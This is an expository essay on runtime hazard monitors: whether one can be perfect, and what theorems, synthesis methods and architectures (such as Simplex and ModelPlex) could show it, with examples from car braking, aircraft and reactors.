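# Whether a perfect runtime monitor for hazards can be built, and how it could be shown to be perfect

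## What a perfect hazard monitor would have to do

A runtime monitor is a component that uses observations of a running system to determine whether to raise an alarm. Monitors shut down nuclear reactors, detect people in the gap between lift doors, and pull up some fighter jets when they are about to hit the ground. Engineers would like a monitor to raise the alarm in every dangerous state and in no other. This raises the questions of whether anyone can build or generate such a monitor and what evidence would justify believing that it is that good. The second question is often harder.

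Automatic emergency braking is the hazard monitor that most drivers already own. Sensors track what lies ahead of the car, and when a collision is imminent the system warns the driver and then applies the brakes. Carmakers now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from IIHS, an American crash-research institute. A federal rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), sets performance tests for cars built from September 2029, though the road-safety regulator proposed in November 2026 to wait until 2031. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes the regulator's administrator as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

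A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm but need not. For the car, it is closing on something solid with too little room to spare. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from people. The plant is in a hazardous state even though nobody is harmed, so an alarm with no accident after it is not necessarily false. Leveson and Thomas also warn against confusing a hazard with its causes, such as brake failure. A monitor that checks only the health of components does not check for the hazard itself, because a car with working brakes can be two metres from a wall at full speed, and a car with no brakes can be parked in a garage.

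A monitor can fail by staying silent when a hazard is present (a missed alarm) or by going off when none is (a false alarm). Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures, respectively. Statisticians usually reverse the numbers, as do Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, so the plain names are less ambiguous. An oracle is an idealised monitor whose verdict is always right.

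A monitor could avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, or avoid missing hazards by always raising one. Both monitors would fail the federal braking tests. In some of these tests, the car must avoid hitting a stationary car, a slower one, or a mannequin of an adult or a child. In others, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, or through a gap of 4.5 metres between two parked cars, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

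Avoiding both errors is hard because harmless and dangerous situations can produce similar readings. A designer who makes the system quicker to brake catches more real obstacles but also makes it brake for more steel plates. The right balance depends on how serious each error is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that many false alarms are acceptable in lift doors, since people can nearly always take the stairs, but the doors must hardly ever miss a person. Their opposite case is Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system on the F-16. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, levelling the wings and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Yet its designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among its requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch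 the system off. Since a system that is off misses every hazard, enough false alarms lead in practice to missed hazards.

### Four links from the hazard to the alarm

Four links connect a danger on the road to the brakes: the hazard in the world, the sensor readings, the monitored property, and the program that checks it. The monitored property is the precise statement about observable quantities that the monitor checks in place of the hazard itself. For example, a computer cannot evaluate "about to crash" directly, but it can check whether the gap divided by the closing speed is less than 1.1 seconds.

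The first link fails when the designers had in mind the wrong danger or too few dangers. A system that brakes only for vehicles and pedestrians does nothing about a flooded road, however well it works. The second link fails when the readings do not carry enough information. If the same trace (the sequence of observations so far) can arise in both a hazardous situation and a harmless one, any monitor that works from the trace alone gives the same verdict in both, and one of those verdicts is wrong. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig 2026), a set of lecture notes, treats this as the normal condition of monitoring, because the observer usually sees only part of what happens, and only up to now. The braking tests avoid much of this difficulty because the testers do not run them in rain or fog, or while driving towards a low sun.

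Some notation helps distinguish the third and fourth links. Let *H* be true when the hazard is present, *φ* when the monitored property signals danger, and *M* when the program raises the alarm. The programmer has to make *M* agree with *φ* on every trace, and the designer has to choose a *φ* that agrees with *H* in every situation. The alarm agrees with the hazard only if both succeed.

The 1.1-second rule shows how a designer can choose the wrong property even if the programmer implements it correctly. A car at speed *v* with a greatest possible deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. On the dry surface that the federal tests specify, *a* is about 10 metres per second squared. From 80 km/h the car then needs about 25 metres, or 1.1 seconds of travel, so if the brakes act at once, the rule triggers them just in time. At 40 km/h the rule triggers them at twice the distance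 the car needs, when the driver might still be about to steer round the obstacle. At 100 km/h it triggers them too late, and the car hits a stationary obstacle at about 45 km/h. On a wet road with half the grip, 1.1 seconds is too late at 80 km/h as well. A better property compares *v*² with 2*a* times the gap, but this moves the difficulty from the property to the readings. The monitor then needs a value for *a*, and a car has little means of measuring a road's grip before it brakes.

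A correct alarm is also useless if it comes too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states in which nothing has yet gone wrong from the smaller set in which harm can still be prevented. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. A useful monitor has to act before the system leaves the smaller set, but not much before, or the alarm becomes a nuisance. The Auto GCAS engineers set this limit using a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers decided that a recovery counted as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, where zero means that the aircraft just scrapes the ground. The monitor therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds in which to start the recovery.

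Some systems have no such window. Bollig describes a small model system in which every error eventually becomes visible in the observations, but with no upper limit on the delay. A monitor for that system would eventually catch every error, but nobody could guarantee that it would do so in time.

### Perfect, correct and reliable

People use "reliable", "correct" and "perfect" loosely, which leads to mistakes in arguments about monitors. A reliable monitor rarely fails. A correct monitor always gives verdicts that agree with its written specification. A perfect monitor will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it is used.

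Littlewood and Rushby developed the notion of perfection with a British nuclear power station, Sizewell B, in mind. Two systems there can each trip the reactor, that is, shut it down. The primary one runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, and the requirement was instead that it should fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, a demand being an occasion on which the reactor needs to trip. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less. It is simple enough that somebody might seriously claim it has no design faults at all. (Worn-out parts can still stop it, but engineers understand those failures better and treat them separately.)

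If demands are independent, a system that fails on average on one demand in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once over a thousand demands, and that chance rises with further use. A perfect system has no faults, so its chance of failing stays at zero however many demands it receives. Perfection is a property of the whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Nobody can be certain that a design is perfect, so assessors can only assign a probability that it is not, called the probability of imperfection.

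Correctness is different again, because it is judged against a written specification. *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring* (Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, 2017) divides it into soundness, meaning that the monitor raises no false alarms, and completeness, meaning that it misses no violations, both relative to the written property. The paper notes that few monitors come with any such assurance, although engineers generally treat the monitor as a trusted part of the system. If the specification is wrong, a correct monitor will do the wrong thing. A specification can also include requirements unrelated to safety, so a monitor that stamps its log entries with the wrong time zone is incorrect but may still be perfect.

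Littlewood and Rushby first define perfection as the absence of critical failures, assuming that the critical properties are the right ones. For monitors, they apply the word only to the monitored property. How closely that property matches the hazard, its fidelity, can be good on one occasion and poor on the next, so they treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. That seems right. Claiming that a monitor is perfect relative to a written property is therefore different from claiming that it is perfect relative to the hazard in the world. The 1.1-second rule, programmed without error, is perfect relative to its written property but still dangerous.

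### A simple monitor beside a complex system

The hope of building a perfect monitor for an imperfect system depends on checking being easier than doing. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with the problem of sorting a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. A short verified routine then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the guarantee would hold even if a human took the fast program's place.

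Control systems are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The monitor has to make a weaker check, which is whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after carrying out the command. If it would not, a simpler controller takes over. Sha and others call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Sha sees the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller of its own and a second one derived from the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The elaborate controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

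In what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture, an operational channel performs the system's functions, and a separate monitor can only raise an alarm. When it does, other systems ignore the operational channel's output. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is an improvement only if something else can take over, such as a second computer, another engine or the pilot. The monitor can be very small because it only has to check a few properties taken from the safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use). It does not have to fly the aircraft or manage its fuel. A program that small can be formally proved correct or generated automatically from its specification. Aircraft guidelines already suggest that an operational channel developed to Level C, two levels below the top, can form part of a Level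 A system if its monitor is Level A.

This approach has become more attractive as engineers have put machine-learned components in control of vehicles and machines, because nobody can fully verify most of those components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the Simplex arrangement for that reason. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and its fallback, the learned component can change every month without recertification. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, argues that this independence from the learned component requires conditions that have gone unstated, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them.

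This architecture has two drawbacks. The monitor can raise false alarms, a risk that did not exist without it. It is also seldom as separate from the system as the diagrams suggest. A fuel monitor may well read the same gauges as the fuel computer, and the people who specified both may share a misunderstanding. A shared fault that disables both the system and its monitor is called a common-cause fault, and simplifying the monitor's program does not remove it.

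Evidence for a perfect monitor can come from theorems about what any observer could recognise, from how engineers built the monitor, from calculations of risk when the hazard is hidden, and from machine-checked proofs of the program. It can also come from test statistics, experiments on hand-written monitors or monitors learned from data, accident records, hazard analyses and safety cases. Hardly any of this evidence covers all four links.

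## Theorems on which hazards can be recognised from observations

Theorems can sometimes show whether an error-free monitor is possible before anyone tries to build one. It is possible for some hazards, but for others the readings do not contain enough information for any program to tell whether the hazard is present. All the theorems concern a model of the system, meaning a precise description of the runs it can produce, so they apply to a real machine only as far as the model describes it accurately.

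### What a finite trace can settle

In the easiest case, the monitor receives every relevant fact and every reading is right. Even then, it has only the trace of the run so far, and a lift may run for years. The theory therefore treats a full run as an infinite sequence of states and a trace as a finite beginning of that sequence.

A monitor might check the requirement "the lift never moves with its doors open". After a given trace, the verdict is true if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, false if every possible continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. For a hazard monitor, the verdict false is the alarm. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a trace definitive if it forces a verdict of true or false. Such a verdict is permanent, because anything that happens later was already among the possible continuations.

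The lift requirement is a safety property, which means that every run that violates it begins with a finite trace that proves the violation, whatever follows. For the lift, that trace ends when it first moves with its doors open. A co-safety property is one where every run that satisfies it begins with a finite trace that proves the satisfaction. "The reactor eventually shuts down" is an example, proved at the moment of shutdown. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb point out in *If At First You Don't Succeed* that a monitor can detect violations of an "always" requirement but never its satisfaction, since the lift could still go wrong later. This hardly matters for an alarm, which only has to detect violations. The reactor requirement is harder to monitor for violations, because no finite trace can prove that a reactor still running today will never shut down.

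A property is monitorable if, whatever the trace so far, some finite continuation would settle it as true or false. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some that are neither. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) discusses the property "either *p* is always true or *q* is eventually true", where *p* might be "the pressure is normal" and *q* "the relief valve opens". This property is monitorable because the valve could open at any time, which would settle it as true. No finite trace can settle it as false, because the valve might still open later. If the pressure leaves its normal range and the valve never opens, a strict monitor therefore stays undecided for ever. A designer who knows that a property is monitorable still has to check which verdicts a monitor could reach.

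Falcone and his co-authors find it unsatisfactory that a strict monitor gives the same verdict, undecided, whether the pressure has been normal throughout or has just become abnormal with the valve shut. They propose finer verdicts that also record whether the requirement would hold if the run stopped now. But these verdicts can change as the run continues. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a flashing light that is required to come on infinitely often. The provisional verdict flips with every flash, although the light is working correctly.

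For some requirements, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", a monitor can never return anything but "undecided". After any finite trace, the requirement fails if only requests follow and holds if only acknowledgements follow. Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect violations. "Every request is acknowledged within five seconds" is a safety property, because a request still unanswered after five seconds is a proven violation. Most hazards come with some kind of deadline, since an alarm is useful only while somebody can still prevent the harm.

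Amjad and colleagues also find that the only properties a monitor is certain to settle on every run are those that are both safety and co-safety, such as "the self-test passes at the second step". They cite a result of Aceto and colleagues that, if a run may also stop at any moment, the only properties a monitor is certain to settle are the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies.

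Suppose that every state either is or is not hazardous, and that the monitor receives the full state. Then "the system never enters a hazardous state" is a safety property. A monitor that raises the alarm at the first hazardous state misses no hazard and raises no false alarm, so a perfect monitor exists in principle.

The monitor must also be able to compute whether a violation has occurred. Falcone and colleagues recount a result of Viswanathan and Kim that a safety property is monitorable in practice only if an algorithm can recognise its violations. Safety requirements for lifts and reactors usually meet this condition, but a requirement that a computer never print the text of a program that would run for ever does not. A violation is complete as soon as the text is printed, but no algorithm can recognise every such text, because that would solve the halting problem.

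A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, so recognising one also requires knowing what might happen next, and a single run shows only what did happen. Achilleos and his co-authors study requirements about what a system is able to do. In one of their examples, a server that is able to receive a query must not also be able to close the connection. A single run begins with only one of these events, so it never proves a violation. Two runs from the same starting state prove a violation if one begins with a query and the other with a closure.

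Even several runs may not be enough to show a violation. Suppose the requirement says that, after a query, the server must not be in a state where it can both answer the query and allocate more memory. One run shows a query followed by an answer, and another shows a query followed by an allocation. The two runs may have reached different states after the query, each allowing only one of those actions. Together they show a violation only if the server behaves deterministically when it receives a query.

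Repeated runs are useful in testing, but a car on the road cannot return to the same instant to observe another possible future. Designers therefore replace the claim about possible futures with a calculation from the present state, such as comparing the car's stopping distance with the gap ahead. This turns the hazard into a property of the current state, which a monitor can check, but the verdict now relies on a model of the brakes and the road.

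### Hazards that the readings do not show directly

Usually the monitor does not receive the full state. The hazard may be a crack inside a pipe or a fault in a component with no sensor, and the monitor has to infer it from other readings. A system is diagnosable if an observer can eventually infer every occurrence of the hidden event with certainty, meaning that every run of the model that fits the observations contains the event. It is diagnosable with delay *D* if the observer can always do this within *D* steps of the event.

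Bollig illustrates the idea with four small systems. Each produces one reading per step, and every reading is *p* as long as nothing goes wrong. A hidden error may occur at any step, or never.

| System | Readings from the error onwards | Can an observer infer the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p*, *p*, then *r* for ever | Yes, two steps later |
| 2 | *p* for ever | Never |
| 3 | One blank, then *p* for ever | Yes, at once |
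| 4 | *p* for any finite number of steps, then *r* for ever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

In the second system a faulty run and a healthy run look exactly alike, and waiting longer does not help.

The third system is diagnosable only because the observer counts steps and so notices when one brings no reading. If blank steps left no mark, the observations would be an unbroken series of *p* with or without the error, as in the second system. Real monitors often face this problem, since many receive messages only when something happens. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) deals with it by numbering the messages, which lets the monitor establish that nothing happened in a given interval. Bollig adds an example with a clock, in which either an error produces an event within the first second, or there is no error and no event arrives until after time 100. If the first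 second passes without an event, there is no error, but a monitor that updates its verdict only when an event arrives cannot report this at one second without a timeout.

In the fourth system, detection depends on the model's assumption that *r* must eventually occur. Bollig notes that in ordinary finite-state models, which contain no such assumption, eventual detection implies detection within a fixed number of steps. An engineer whose model behaves like the fourth system has assumed that some process will end but has not specified a time limit for it. Specifying one would also limit the detection delay.

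### The argument from indistinguishable runs

The second system illustrates a general limit on monitors. A monitor gives the same verdict whenever it observes the same trace, so it cannot be right about both a hazardous run and a safe run that produce the same trace. This limit applies to any monitor, whether it is a hand-written rule or a neural network trained on a million hours of data.

Randomising the monitor does not help either. If it raises the alarm with probability *q* on the shared trace, it stays silent on the hazardous run with probability 1 − *q* and raises a false alarm on the safe run with probability *q*. The two error rates add up to one, so a designer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

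Bollig also proves the converse. A system fails to be diagnosable with delay *D* exactly when it has two runs whose observations are identical until *D* steps after an error in the first run, while the second run is still free of errors. If no such pair exists, a monitor can raise the alarm within *D* steps of every error, and never raise a false one, by raising it as soon as every run of the model that fits the observations contains an error. An engineer can therefore check whether a perfect monitor is possible, relative to the model, by searching for such a pair. If the search finds one, the remedy is to add a sensor that distinguishes the two runs or to change the system.

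A monitor does not need to distinguish between situations that call for the same action. A car that cannot tell whether the object ahead is a wall or a stationary lorry should brake in either case. *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (2026) makes this precise for the maintenance of machines that wear out in several ways at once. It calls a record decision sufficient if every explanation that fits the record leads to the same decision about whether the machine has passed a threshold, even if the record does not show how much each kind of wear contributed. The paper also warns that a set of sensors that can tell single faults apart may still leave the decision open when several faults occur together and the records only partly label them.

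Diagnosability also lets a single observer confirm that no error has occurred. Bollig shows that an observer can detect every error within *D* steps exactly when, on every healthy run, it can confirm the absence of errors with a lag of *D* steps. This equivalence can fail when several monitors observe different parts of a system without sharing their readings. In one of Bollig's examples, an error produces one of two signals, and each monitor can receive only one of them. Whichever monitor receives the signal can raise the alarm. But a monitor that has received no signal can never confirm that no error has occurred, because the other monitor may already have received one. Two redundant monitors that don't share readings can therefore be weaker than a single monitor that receives both sets.

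These theorems all require a model of the system. Without one, an observer has to allow for every possible sequence of events, including, for any run with a hidden hazard, an otherwise identical run without it, so no hidden hazard is diagnosable. Any claim that a monitor detects hidden hazards without error therefore depends on an assumption about how the system behaves, for example that a cracked pipe always loses pressure within a minute. If one cracked pipe in a thousand holds its pressure, the theorem is still true of the model, but the monitor misses that crack.

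### How hard the conditions are to check

The search for lookalikes takes fairly little computing time, which grows as a polynomial in the size of the model and in *D*. The usual method runs two copies of the model side by side, keeps only the steps on which both produce the same reading, and looks for a path on which one copy has an error and the other stays healthy for *D* steps. A model with a thousand states has a million pairs of states, which a computer can search easily. In practice, the difficulty is the size of the model. Thirty components that can each be on or off already give about a billion states, and hence about a billion billion pairs.

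Checking whether a property is monitorable is harder. For properties written in linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual notation for statements with "always", "eventually" and "until", the problem is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Every known method for the hardest of those problems can take exponential time, but engineers often write short formulas, so the bound is less of an obstacle in practice.

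Clocks make some questions about observers undecidable. A timed automaton is a finite-state model with clocks that it can reset and compare with whole numbers, which suits a requirement such as "within five seconds". Bollig shows that an algorithm can still decide whether an observer will detect every error within *D* time units. But no algorithm can decide, for every timed automaton, whether the observer will never be able to infer a hidden event. Security engineers call this second property opacity, and they want it because it keeps the hidden event secret.

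A perfect monitor depends on diagnosability, which is an easier question than opacity. One pair of lookalikes is enough to refute diagnosability, while establishing opacity requires showing that every run with the secret has a lookalike without it.

No algorithm can decide for every timed automaton whether the property it specifies is monitorable. It is not known whether such an algorithm exists for the full timed version of LTL that Bollig uses. However, requirements of the form "at every moment, some condition on the past holds" are always monitorable, and there is a method for building the monitor. An example is "Whenever the reactor is running, the pump has been checked within the last hour". Bollig warns that even if a timed system is diagnosable, a monitor of a given practical type may not be able to diagnose it.

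### Lost, repeated and corrupted readings

The theorems so far assume that every reading arrives intact and in order. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) drops this assumption. It mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones can produce spurious readings, which forces engineers to tune monitors by hand. The framework allows four kinds of damage to a trace: a reading may repeat, disappear, swap places with its neighbour, or change into a different one.

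The effect of lost, repeated or reordered readings depends on the property being checked. "The pressure spiked at some point" can still be checked if readings are repeated or reordered, since neither adds or removes a spike, but losing readings can hide one. "The valve opened before the pump started" becomes uncertain if even two neighbouring readings can swap.

Suppose a monitor should raise the alarm once the pressure has spiked at least *k* times, but up to *l* readings may be corrupted. Ferguson and his co-authors prove that if the monitor receives *k* + *l* spikes, at least *k* of them were real, and that no less demanding test guarantees this. With *k* = 3 and *l* = 2, the monitor must wait for five spikes to rule out a false alarm.

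A monitor that waits for five spikes can miss the hazard, because corruption can also erase spikes, so five real ones may arrive as three. The hazard begins at three real spikes, but this monitor is certain to raise the alarm only after seven. A monitor that raises the alarm at the first spike it receives never misses the hazard, because at most two of three real spikes can vanish, but a single corrupted reading can cause a false alarm. No threshold avoids both errors, because a run with one real spike and a run with five can each arrive as three. This is the argument from indistinguishable runs again, except that here noise makes the runs look the same.

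A second channel can remove some of them. Suppose one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring readings and another may corrupt a single reading. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if both channels deliver the same three readings in the same order, and no two of the three could be true at once, then the first two are correct. Neither channel alone could establish this. The result depends on the channels failing in different ways, so two sensors with the same weakness would not provide it.

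*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* points out that when a channel can lose any number of messages, a monitor may receive only a finite part of an infinite run, however long it waits. The monitor cannot detect a safety violation in the missing part.

Measurement noise makes diagnosability a matter of degree, because a thermometer is usually slightly wrong and rarely very wrong. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) measures the separation between the predictions of the true fault and those of the wrong hypotheses, relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. If the separation is large, an observer can consistently tell the faults apart despite the noise. Zero separation corresponds to two identical traces and makes reliable identification by this method impossible.

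The separation also depends on the commands that the system receives during the measurement, so faults that look alike under one set of commands may look different under another. For example, a car's sensor readings may be the same on wet and dry roads while it is cruising, but might differ when the brakes are applied lightly. Designers must decide whether the monitor may interfere with the system to get a better reading, which would probably be unacceptable to the pilot of a fighter aircraft.

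The amount of information matters as well as its accuracy. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) considers systems that drift away from balance when left alone, such as a broomstick on a fingertip. Small uncertainties about the system's state grow. If they double at every step, an observer needs at least one new bit per step to keep up. The paper proves that, however the system is observed, the average squared error cannot stay bounded unless the observations deliver information at a certain minimum rate. Additional random disturbances do not lower that minimum. A monitor tracking an unstable machine will therefore lose track of its state if the sensor is too slow or noisy to reach this rate, whatever software the monitor runs.

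Theorems are strong evidence only if their proofs are right, and this literature contains mistakes. Ferguson et al. show that a published theorem about combining kinds of noise is false as written, although a weaker version holds and is enough for the original purpose. Amjad et al. report that Aceto et al. refuted a claim by Falcone et al. about which properties their definitions of monitorability cover. Amjad et al. checked all their own definitions and proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in more than 2,900 lines of code. The central argument about indistinguishable runs is three lines long, so it does not need a computer check.

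### Systems that mix software and physics

A braking car is a hybrid system because its speed and position change continuously while its software switches between modes such as cruising and braking. The ideal monitor for a hybrid system would contain the exact boundary between the states from which the system can reach harm and those from which it cannot. Finding that boundary means solving the reachability problem, which is to determine whether a system can get from a given starting state to a given bad state.

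No algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether the system reaches a given state. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved in 1995 that this problem is undecidable even for very simple systems, which have ordinary clocks plus a single quantity that can change at two different rates. Their proof shows that such systems can simulate any computer program. For example, if a tank drains at two units per second and a clock starts from zero when the draining starts, the clock shows half the original level when the tank is empty. The system can therefore store a whole number *n* as the level 1/2ⁿ, add one by halving the level, and subtract one by doubling it. Two such counters, with a test for zero, are enough to carry out any program. An algorithm that could always tell whether the system reaches a given state could therefore tell whether any program ever halts, which Turing proved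 impossible in 1936.

For some classes of system, an algorithm can decide whether a hazard is reachable. In a timed automaton, every clock runs at the same rate, and the model compares clocks only with whole numbers. Alur and Dill showed that the infinitely many clock readings then fall into finitely many groups that behave alike, so an algorithm can examine every group. Henzinger and his co-authors found a larger such class, in which quantities may change at different rates, each within fixed limits. The system must reset a quantity whenever it changes the limits on that quantity's rate. This rules out the halving trick, because the tank has to keep its level when it switches from filling to draining. It also rules out most vehicles, since a car does not reset its speed when its software changes from cruising to braking.

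Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every system, but a particular system may still be analysable. For a simple model of braking in a straight line, the stopping-distance formula gives the exact boundary. For a more complicated system, someone may find a proof that a general algorithm would miss.

Engineers can also approximate the set of states from which harm is reachable. If they can compute a larger set that certainly contains all of these states, a monitor that raises the alarm throughout the larger set misses no hazard in the model, but it raises false alarms in the states that were safe. An approximation that includes only states from which harm is reachable, but not all of them, avoids false alarms and misses some hazards. A monitor needs the exact set only if it must avoid both errors right up to the boundary.

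Few real monitors have to meet that standard. Auto GCAS, for instance, has its 1.5-second window, so a computed boundary that is early by less than that, and never late, causes neither a missed alarm nor a false one. For a monitor with such a window, the harder problem is usually telling from the readings which side of the boundary the system is on, because of hidden hazards and noise.

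## Generating a monitor from a specification or a model of the system

When a perfect monitor for a property is possible, engineers can often generate the program instead of writing it by hand, with a proof that it gives the right verdict on every trace. If they generate it from a written rule, the proof covers the link between the monitored property *φ* and the program *M*. Starting from a model of the machine can extend the proof to part of the link between *φ* and the hazard *H*, as far as the model is accurate.

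### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose a gas burner must obey the rule "gas may flow without a flame for at most two consecutive readings". Call a reading unlit if the gas is on and there is no flame. In LTL the rule becomes "always: not (unlit now, unlit at the next reading, and unlit at the one after that)".

Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes the standard way of turning such a formula into a monitor. The generator first builds two automata, machines that move between finitely many states as readings arrive. One accepts exactly the infinite runs that obey the rule, and the other exactly those that break it. The generator then discards every state from which the automaton can no longer accept any run. If the readings so far leave the first automaton with no possible state, every continuation breaks the rule and the verdict is false. If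 they leave the second with none, the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

These automata are nondeterministic, so the same readings can lead to several different states. After two unlit readings, for example, the automaton for rule-breaking runs may be in any of three states, because the series of three that breaks the rule could begin at any unlit reading. A monitor must give a definite answer, so the generator replaces each automaton with a deterministic version, in which each state stands for a set of the original states. It then combines the two versions into one machine and merges states that always lead to the same verdicts, which leaves four states for the burner.

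| State | What has happened | Next state if the reading is unlit | Next state otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unlit reading just now | 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| 1 | One unlit reading | 2 | 0 | Undecided |
| 2 | Two unlit readings in a row | Alarm | 0 | Undecided |
| Alarm | Three in a row at some point | Alarm | Alarm | False |

Suppose the gas is off at the first reading, and the next six readings are unlit, unlit, lit, unlit, unlit, unlit. The machine passes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2, then reaches the alarm at the seventh reading. No state has the verdict "true", as is usual for an "always" rule.

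Leucker restates a theorem from earlier work with Bauer and Schallhart that, for every LTL formula and every finite trace, the generated machine outputs exactly the verdict the definition requires. The machine therefore misses no violation of *φ*, raises no false alarm about one, and raises each alarm at the first reading that makes the violation certain.

In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although no smaller machine of this kind would do the same job. Most of the extra computation this requires happens before the system runs. In the experiments of *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), the time to generate a monitor grew exponentially with the number of operators in the formula, while the time to run it depended only on the length of the trace. Formula progression, which Amjad and colleagues discuss,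 avoids building the machine in advance. After each reading, the monitor rewrites the formula into a requirement on the rest of the run. After one unlit reading, the burner's requirement becomes "the next two readings are not both unlit, and the original rule holds from now on".

In systems with several processors, two independent events may arrive in either order by chance, so the verdict of a rule that depends on their order would also depend on chance. Leucker contributes a version of the construction for a logic that cannot distinguish such orders, so the monitor gives the same verdict for all of them, but its size can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

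The theorem concerns only the rule as written, and the burner's rule has gaps. If the readings repeat the pattern unlit, unlit, lit forever, gas escapes unburned at two out of three readings and the monitor never raises the alarm. The rule also counts readings, not seconds. With one reading per second, the alarm comes after two to three seconds of unlit gas. If a new sensor takes a reading every ten seconds, the alarm comes after twenty to thirty seconds, although the formula and the machine are unchanged.

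*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a monitor cannot leave its alarm state, because a verdict of false is permanent. After a technician has relit the burner, the monitor is still in that state and cannot detect a new violation. Restarting it fixes this but erases everything it had recorded. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, generates monitors with a reset signal, which makes them evaluate the rule afresh from the current reading while keeping what earlier readings revealed about the system's state.

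### Adding knowledge of the system

The basic construction treats the system as a black box that might do anything next. As a result, the monitor never reaches a verdict on many useful rules. Tian cites experiments by Bauer and colleagues in which 44 per cent of the formulas were not monitorable.

Engineers usually know more than that about their machine, so Tian's generator also accepts a model of the system and considers only the continuations that the model allows. Suppose the igniter needs three more readings to recharge after a misfire, and the gas valve stays open throughout. A monitor with this assumption can raise the alarm at the misfire, because every continuation that the model allows contains three unlit readings in a row, while the black-box monitor has to wait until those readings have happened.

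Assumptions also let a monitor check rules about quantities that have no sensor. If the burner has no flame detector, but in the model the exhaust is hot exactly when there is a flame, the monitor can use a thermometer in the exhaust instead. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) does the same for rules with time limits, and allows for uncertainty in both the readings and when they were taken.

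A false assumption can produce a wrong verdict, so Tian adds a fourth verdict, "out of model", for traces that contradict the model, such as one showing a hot exhaust while the gas is off. This verdict catches a false assumption only when the contradiction appears in the readings. If the thermometer sticks at "hot" while the burner is running and the flame then goes out, the readings still fit the model, and the monitor raises no alarm while gas fills the room. Tian also shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard computationally as model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a system model that many engineers use monitors to avoid.

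### From a physical model to an alarm

For machines with continuous motion, engineers can start from a model of the physics. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, illustrate their method with a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level *x*, chooses a flow, and acts again within *ε* seconds. If the tank holds at most *m* litres, any inflow up to (*m* − *x*)/*ε* litres per second is safe, because it cannot make the tank overflow before the controller acts again. With 98 litres in a 100-litre tank and a controller that acts at least every four seconds, the limit is half a litre per second. Mitsch and Platzer express the tank and its controller as a single program in a logic for hybrid systems, where one can prove that the level always stays between zero and *m*.

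This proof is about the model, but a real controller may contain a bug or a real valve may stick. ModelPlex therefore derives from the verified model a second formula, which relates two successive measurements and is true exactly when some run of the model leads from the first to the second. As long as the measurements pass this check, the real run matches one that the safety proof covers. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares the resulting monitor to a Simplex monitor that checks the physics as well as the controller's commands.

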